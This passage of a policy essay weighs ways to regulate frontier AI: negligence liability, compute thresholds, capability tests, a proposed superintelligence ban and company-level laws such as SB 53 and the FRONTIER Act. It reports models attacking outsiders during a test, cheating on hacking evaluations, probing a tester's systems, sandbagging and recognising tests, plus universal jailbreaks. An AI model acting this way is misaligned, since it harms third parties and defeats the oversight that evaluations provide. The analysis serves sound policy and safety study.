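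Computer-crime law is a poor fit for this attack. The main US statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Negligence law fits better, because a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have left its monitors off. Hugging Face would still have to show the kind of loss that courts compensate, and it has so far worked with OpenAI on the investigation. Criminal law as written is adequate for deliberate attacks by people using AI, but enforcing it depends on the police finding the attacker.

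The sceptic's case is stronger on punishment than on prevention. A judgment against OpenAI would warn every other developer and might lead them to monitor their tests without an inspector. But the public was fortunate that the first large case, which would provide that warning, involved private data at an AI company. Negligence law also doesn't generally require developers to disclose near misses. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, then notified the affected organisations, which might otherwise never have traced the intrusions to Claude.

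## Regulating models by computing power or tested capability

Negligence law can make a developer pay after its AI agents break into someone's computers, but a government that wants to prevent the break-in has to decide beforehand which models need watching. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for making that decision in advance. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and some may have disagreed with parts of the paper.

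They were worried about general-purpose models that might, for example, let an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. They argue that rules on particular uses would miss some of these risks, for three reasons:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
2. Nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model that many people can use.
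3. Models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people whom no regulator can reach.

Rules should begin while the developer is still building the model. Anderljung and colleagues propose official safety standards, a duty to tell regulators about the most advanced projects, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

This argument does not cover most robots and driverless cars. The paper excludes models with one narrow purpose, on the grounds that more targeted laws should cover them. A model that steers a machine also usually has to be small enough to run on board. The largest general-purpose models affect the physical world mainly by getting into computers or by helping a person who then acts.

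### The three premises since 2023

As developers train larger models, the average error falls smoothly, but particular skills can seem to appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cite unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Sceptics reply that some of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only when every digit is right, it scores 3% when it gets each digit right half the time, 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. All-or-nothing scoring may still be the better measure for a regulator, since an attack that is four-fifths correct usually fails.

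The break-ins of 2026 support the first premise only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic were running hacking tests because they expected their models to be good at hacking, but they didn't expect what the models did with that skill. In July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A test of ability would have shown that Mythos 5 was good at hacking, but it wouldn't have predicted whom the model would attack.

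Model safeguards can still be bypassed, although they have improved a lot. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Needing several hours of expert work will deter casual misuse, but not an intelligence service.

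Anderljung and colleagues also agree with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor later said about phishing emails. They write that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on facts the developer can't see. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they want safeguards at every stage, including training, because nobody can list all the places where an attack might arrive.

As evidence that models spread, the 2023 paper cites Meta's LLaMA, whose weights users posted online within about a week of its limited release to researchers. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and reported results similar to o1's on mathematics and coding tests. Running such a model still takes expensive hardware, which slows its spread a little.

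Fast spread can also be an argument against regulation, since restricting the original developer may gain only a few months, as Schneier says of banning a single model. Anderljung and colleagues compare the delay to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. A few months could be very valuable to a waterworks, but only if it uses them to close the security holes a new model can find.

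### Counting the operations

If rules have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, they need a trigger that officials can check early. The usual choice is training compute. For the kind of network behind most language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

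A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. Its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, where extra duties begin, and well below 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used at the time, could do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would keep 10,000 chips busy for 19 weeks. Chips often run at well under half their top speed, so training might take a year. Only a wealthy company could do this, and its suppliers would notice.

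The formula is easy to misapply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

### The line at 10^26

The 10^26 figure appeared in a footnote to the 2023 paper, as an estimate of the operations needed for a training run larger than any up to then. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted it that October. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by outside estimates, so the threshold was roughly five times that amount.

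The order didn't require anyone to get permission. Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, explain how they protected the weights from theft, and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

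President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A few weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, probably one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order therefore produced little evidence about whether reporting at that level makes anyone safer.

California's SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

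Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection is correct, but it is a reason to add rules for smaller models, which the bill wouldn't have prevented. The second is essentially the argument for use-based rules. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold but relies mostly on disclosure.

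### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to identify which models deserve a closer look. They regard compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses. They would base the choice of safeguards on tests of the model.

For that first step, compute has several practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. It's easy to calculate, and a company that rents out computing can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training with more compute also costs more money, so the threshold excludes university laboratories and start-ups. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which still serves the regulator's aim.

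Alternatives to compute thresholds are hard to use early in a model's development. Nobody knows before release how many users a model will have, and its abilities are uncertain until someone tests it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways around the thresholds but still concludes that lawmakers rely on them mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

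### What the count leaves out

A smaller training run has become a less reliable sign of a weaker model since developers learned to get more out of a model after training. A *reasoning model* writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more. None of this run-time computing counts towards a training threshold. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, let it work ten times longer on each problem, and still stay below a threshold of 10^26.

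Many copies of a model working together can also do things that one copy can't. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. If each had run on the 400-billion-parameter model and written a million tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, together they would have used roughly 10^21 operations. That is a tiny fraction of what it took to train the model, so their cooperation would not have affected whether a law based on computing power covered the model.

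Compute thresholds can also miss capable models that take little compute to train. DeepSeek's R1 competed with OpenAI's o1, even though its base model had used only a third of the compute at which the EU's duties begin. Heim and Koessler accept that some models below the threshold will be dangerous and would leave part of that problem to other laws. This works better for a narrow tool that designs toxins than for a general-purpose model that can do almost anything a larger one can.

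People also disagree about which work counts as training. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called *pre-training*, and then improve it with further training on particular tasks. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total computing used, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the later stages and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

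The 1% figure is out of date. In July 2025 xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 to reason by trial and error "at pretraining scale". If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 on this later stage, the EU's method counts both, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler's method counts only the pre-training, which puts the same model below the threshold.

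The student models in Waymo's taxis raise a similar problem, because the law has to specify whether the computing power counted for a student includes what was used to train its teacher. Excluding the teacher's computing power would let a developer use a covered model to produce an uncovered one with many of the same skills, but including it could bring a small parcel-sorting model under the law because it learned from a very large one.

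### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers also keep reaching the same performance with less training compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on language models released up to 2023, so it doesn't include gains from reasoning.

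The table applies these rates to a model that would have needed exactly 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023. It shows how many operations would be enough to match that model later.

| Date | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
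| December 2026 | 5 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

At the middle rate, a developer could now match the model with a twenty-seventh of the compute, which is below even the EU's threshold. If models became dangerous at 10^26 in 2023, that threshold would miss many dangerous models today.

The largest training runs have meanwhile grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, the largest run would now be about 80 times as large as in October 2023. The same compute threshold may therefore be too high to catch every dangerous model and too low to single out the most advanced ones. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover a fixed level of danger, or keep raising it to supervise only the leading developers. Heim and Koessler recognise both pressures and recommend regular updates, which an agency can make more easily than a legislature.

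### Testing what a model can do

A law could use a dangerous ability itself as the trigger, rather than a proxy for it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. In the hacking tests, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the model has to retrieve a hidden flag. To test biological skills, researchers can compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Tests of autonomy measure whether an agent can complete a long task alone, such as renting a server and copying itself onto it.

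A low score may mean only that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities, and nobody can test every task. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's abilities grow when it gets better tools and that users keep finding skills the developer missed.

Scores can also be too high if models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in hacking tests. The models cheated in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475) of runs. They searched for answers online or attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

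Testers need to read what a model did as well as its score, because the score alone can be misleading about whether the model can hack. A model that copies an answer from the internet hasn't shown that it can hack, while one that breaks into the scoring computer to get the answer has failed the exercise but clearly demonstrated the ability. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

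Even a fairly accurate test can raise many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Testing all 200 would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. Now suppose the regulator tests only the 40 models above a computing-power threshold, and these include 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The test would flag about 8 dangerous models and 3 harmless ones. The regulator would run 160 fewer tests and wrongly flag about 16 fewer harmless models, but would miss about one more dangerous model. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the missed model could do.

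Lawmakers also have to decide whether a rule applies when it is uncertain what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help with making weapons, although it hadn't established that the model did. A law that required proof of this ability wouldn't have covered the model. To cover it, the law would have had to apply whenever the ability couldn't be ruled out.

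### Reasons not to look

If the duties begin only when a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer can avoid them by not running the test. It could also run the test with poor tools and little time. An engineer who spends another month getting the model to hack better might make the company miss its release date.

The simplest remedy is to base the duty to test on something other than the test result. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, a developer has to test any model that crosses the compute threshold, whatever the developer expects to find. The law could also treat a model as dangerous until someone has tested it properly, which would give the developer a reason to test.

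The government could do the testing itself. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a federal programme for this. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would look for loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which includes a model hiding what it can do. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, welcomes the bill's requirement that developers disclose an advanced system's data, weights and architecture before deployment.

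The bill hasn't become law. A programme like this would make it harder for a developer to avoid unfavourable findings, but it would also gather the weights of the most capable models in a government office, making it a target for hackers. Since the duty starts at deployment, it might not cover an internal model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### Models that recognise the test

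Even an honest and thorough tester may get the wrong answer if the model detects that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways a model might respond. It might *sandbag*, deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, which would make a test of dangerous abilities useless as a trigger for regulation. Or it might behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make a test of its conduct misleading.

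In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also says that a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on its own initiative or because a person told it to. A developer could give that instruction to stay under a legal threshold.

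AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

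The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which doesn't show that it was sure of this or acted on it to fool the testers. The figure also comes from an alignment evaluation, which examines what a model chooses to do, so it provides little direct evidence about sandbagging on tests of hacking or biology.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal states to check whether awareness of a test seems to affect the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it seemed to do so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator can't correct the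 test results for the effect of awareness.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave worse. When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's test, it often reasoned that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's output states that it believed nothing was real. Their advice makes sense for a legal trigger too, because otherwise a model's claim to have noticed the test could excuse any failure.

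Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and more realistic tests will help only while models can't tell them from real use. A tester can make sandbagging harder by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps. This requires access to the weights or to the developer's training tools. A law that relies on capability tests therefore has to give testers more access to the model than ordinary customers have.

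### A ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal for a capability trigger is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which generally means AI that far surpasses human thinking, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

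Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, so the definition became somewhat narrower. It still does not specify which domains count or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. These details matter because a model might exceed the average person in most academic subjects long before it could run a country.

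Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and that the government should instead enforce its existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. But enforcement would come too late if an AI system had already disempowered the people who enforce those laws. Raus also expects China to ignore any ban. The ban's sponsors would have the new department seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them.

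The ban has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, the latter in a personal capacity. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but Trump, who has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, could veto the bill.

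Most of the dispute is about what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call between them describe five:

- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
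- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", according to the early summary. Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

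Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits the bill lists. They could reply that automating the whole research process requires much more than speeding up parts of it. But the bill also covers a system that "greatly" accelerates research, without defining that word. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research, and leaves open whether doubling would be enough.

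Deception is an even broader trait. A model that can play poker or write a convincing villain has some capacity to deceive, and so does almost any chatbot that can keep a surprise party secret. Whether a model's ability to help with weapons is dangerous depends on how much it adds to what a chemistry student could find in a library. Hacking skill is hard to remove because a model uses much of the same skill to find and fix flaws in a utility's software.

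A supporter might answer that the bill is deliberately broad. If today's models are already helping to build the ones that could escape human control, a law that exempted them would come too late. That position is coherent, but Casar has also said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly about medical breakthroughs. Because the bill forbids possession as well as development, it could also apply to a hospital that had downloaded a capable model to help its doctors.

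Measurable levels would fix part of this. The bill could, for example, ban a system that completes a set share of AI research projects without human help, and send weaker systems to the new department for review. The levels would still depend on tests that models can recognise and cheat on. If a test only triggers a review, an error loses the developer some time and money, but under this bill an error could decide whether somebody goes to prison. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. It would drop the clause on deception but would still have to define how much help with research is too much.

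## Regulating the company that builds the model

Errors in capability tests matter less if the law doesn't use those tests to decide which companies it covers. A company can skip a test that might give an inconvenient result, but it can't easily hide that it spent $2 billion on AI research last year. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to start from the companies that build it. They count five to ten such companies in the United States.

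### Risks that come from the company

Their main argument is that some dangers don't come from any particular model or use. A developer might discover a much better way to train models and fail to stop a foreign government from stealing it. An employee might sabotage the developer's security software. Managers might secretly abolish the committee responsible for catching both problems. Lawmakers could try to regulate dangerous training methods directly, but they would have to describe the methods, which might help a foreign government copy them.

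Other dangers come from how a company combines or uses its models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could help somebody build a weapon. A company might also keep its best model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets. The risk would then depend partly on the staff and software around the model.

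Internal use is a weaker example than the others, because a law on models can cover it if the law's duties begin during training. But no rule about a model's properties makes a company protect its research secrets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to change more slowly than models. The move to reasoning models in 2024 undermined thresholds based on training compute, but the leading developers stayed mostly the same. Whoever writes a rule that applies to each new model must also decide when a modified model counts as new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. This would reduce the problem of definition but not remove it, because somebody would still have to define "major".

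Supporters of regulating the company cite finance as a precedent. Regulators supervise banks as well as financial products because a bank's failings can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law mostly deals with one product at a time, since careless management doesn't make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles a bank because it keeps changing the model, the filters and the monitoring. A developer that publishes its weights is more like a drug company, because nothing it does later affects the published copies.

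Banking also shows the risk of relying on size thresholds. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion shortly before it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the lighter rules. It also found that supervisors had seen some of the problems but acted too slowly, which a better threshold wouldn't have fixed.

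### Who is covered, and what they must do

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models that learn from broad data and could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computing.

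A company that spends $1.8 billion might try to avoid regulation by splitting the work between two subsidiaries. Banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be obvious among so few developers.

The same trigger can come with light or heavy duties. A developer that spends $3 billion a year might only have to publish a yearly statement about its risks. Under stricter rules, it might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire outside auditors before it makes risky decisions. Under the strictest, government inspectors might watch it constantly, as they do a nuclear plant. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options.

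A law can also use a property of a company's models to decide whether the company is covered, then impose duties on the whole company. For example, it could require any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to screen its employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, and most actual laws and bills resemble it.

### The laws and the bills

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) all base their rules on both the size of the company and the computing used to train a model. The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June and has since turned into a draft bill, does the same. The table shows the rules for larger developers, who have most of the duties.

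| | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500m in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report incidents within 15 days | State emergency office; attorney general sues | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, after amendment | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
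| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus at least $1bn of AI spending and more than $50m of revenue over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general sue | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an order to stop | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations, plus over $500m of yearly AI revenue or $1bn of yearly research | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators | Commerce Department | Fines that grow with worldwide revenue | Private draft |

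The triggers and fines in the last row come from Anthropic's June framework. New York has in effect followed the banking precedent, since its Department of Financial Services also supervises banks.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits. The laws otherwise have a lot in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in state and foreign rules, including a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework and risk assessment.

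The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. Developers that also meet the spending and revenue tests in the table need a safety framework and an audit. Those in the top tier, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, must also hire a licensed assessor.

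Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that an earlier draft from June used a simpler threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to research spending spares start-ups. The bill counts spending by affiliates, which should prevent companies from splitting up to avoid coverage. However, in what looks like a drafting slip, its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a directly owned subsidiary might not count.

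The FRONTIER Act would require reports of many more incidents than California's SB 53. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify on that ground. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

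Obernolte, the bill's main author, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

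### Audits required by law

The FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly audit of whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which a developer with a poor framework could pass by following it. The second applies only to the largest developers. At least every six months, a licensed *independent verification organisation* judges whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad one.

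The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. If the assessor expects $150 billion of benefits, the model could pass. The bill could therefore allow a very profitable model to carry a risk that few people living near it would accept.

The developer hires its own assessor, as under the White House accord, but the assessor needs a government licence and must show that it is independent of the industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had given a proper warning and the developer had ignored it. But the bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. That protection may be needed to attract enough firms, but it leaves the risk of losing the licence as their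 main incentive to be thorough.

It isn't clear that anyone can do these independent assessments yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint from OpenAI because its audits and tests rely on methods that don't exist. Anthropic also acknowledges in its framework that independent evaluation is not a mature field. The FRONTIER Act lets would-be assessors propose their own methods when they apply for a licence. The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after officials first license an organisation that can take on clients, so it won't take effect if they never license one.

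### The power to stop a model

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model, including one that its developer uses only internally.

Suppose the commerce secretary learns on 1 March that intruders are about to use a model to open valves at several chemical plants. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order that day, and wouldn't have to warn the developer first if there was no time. The order could stop the model or block only some users. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire by 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. The developer couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional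 grounds. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would not let the Commerce Department suspend a model on its own. The department would need to ask a federal court in Washington to do it, and no other department or official could suspend the model either.

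Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the court could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and both follow SB 53. So neither would let officials stop a model because it was about to help someone kill 40 people by poisoning a small town's water.

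The two texts differ more on which causes of harm count. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident. A fault that made household robots kill one person in each of 60 homes would probably not count, and stopping those robots would fall under product-safety law.

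*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the need for a judge's approval before the government halts a model. Cimino says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that courts can already act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. Thezvi replies that losing control of an AI may be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards.

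A mistaken order would be expensive. If a company earned $40 billion a year from one model, a 45-day halt would cost it about $5 billion in sales. The government has also shown that it will stop models without a special law. Its export controls in June cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and the Cato Institute complained that it gave no public explanation. Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

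The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim to be acting for another reason. Cimino says Anthropic's draft wouldn't replace export controls either, so it might not have prevented the order against the company's models.

Anthropic's June framework contains a compromise that seems better than either text. The government could impose a temporary halt in an emergency, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were five days, for example, the secretary could protect the chemical plants on 1 March, and the developer would be before a judge within the week.

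### Four awkward companies

Suppose a firm with 60 employees and a budget of $80 million finds a way to train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and the model is very good at breaking into industrial control systems. None of the triggers in the table would cover the firm, nor would Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The commerce secretary couldn't use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to stop the model, because that power applies only above 10^26 operations. Officials must consider more efficient training when they review the bill's thresholds, but they can only raise them, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower them.

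Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on large companies may be inadequate if dangerous models spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They would spend heavily on protecting infrastructure. They think strict limits on who may possess a model might become necessary, but worry about the effect on personal liberty.

Rules are also hard to enforce against a foreign developer of open weights. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "foreign commerce", so the company would have the same legal duties as an American one. But it may have no American assets to seize, and an order to stop can't delete the copies that people already have. When another developer fine-tunes a model, the bill also counts the operations used in the original training. A start-up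 in Ohio that adapted the Chinese model for warehouse robots might become a "frontier developer", although it would know little about how the original was trained.

A rich company that trains nothing advanced is easier to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording excludes a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on driving software, because the software has one narrow purpose, but it would include a retailer that spent $1.2 billion on a mediocre general chatbot. A compute threshold like the one in SB 53 would usually exclude the retailer, which is a good reason to combine the two tests. The threshold would also leave most robot makers to machinery law, because their models are usually small.

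The worst gap is for a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Suppose it has raised $5 billion, spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it uses only for more research. Without revenue, it wouldn't count as a large developer under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill would make it report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, or have to publish anything about the model before releasing it. This is very close to the hidden internal use that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about. Their trigger would cover the laboratory, and so would Anthropic's, which can be met by research spending instead of revenue.

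### Do large developers write the rules?

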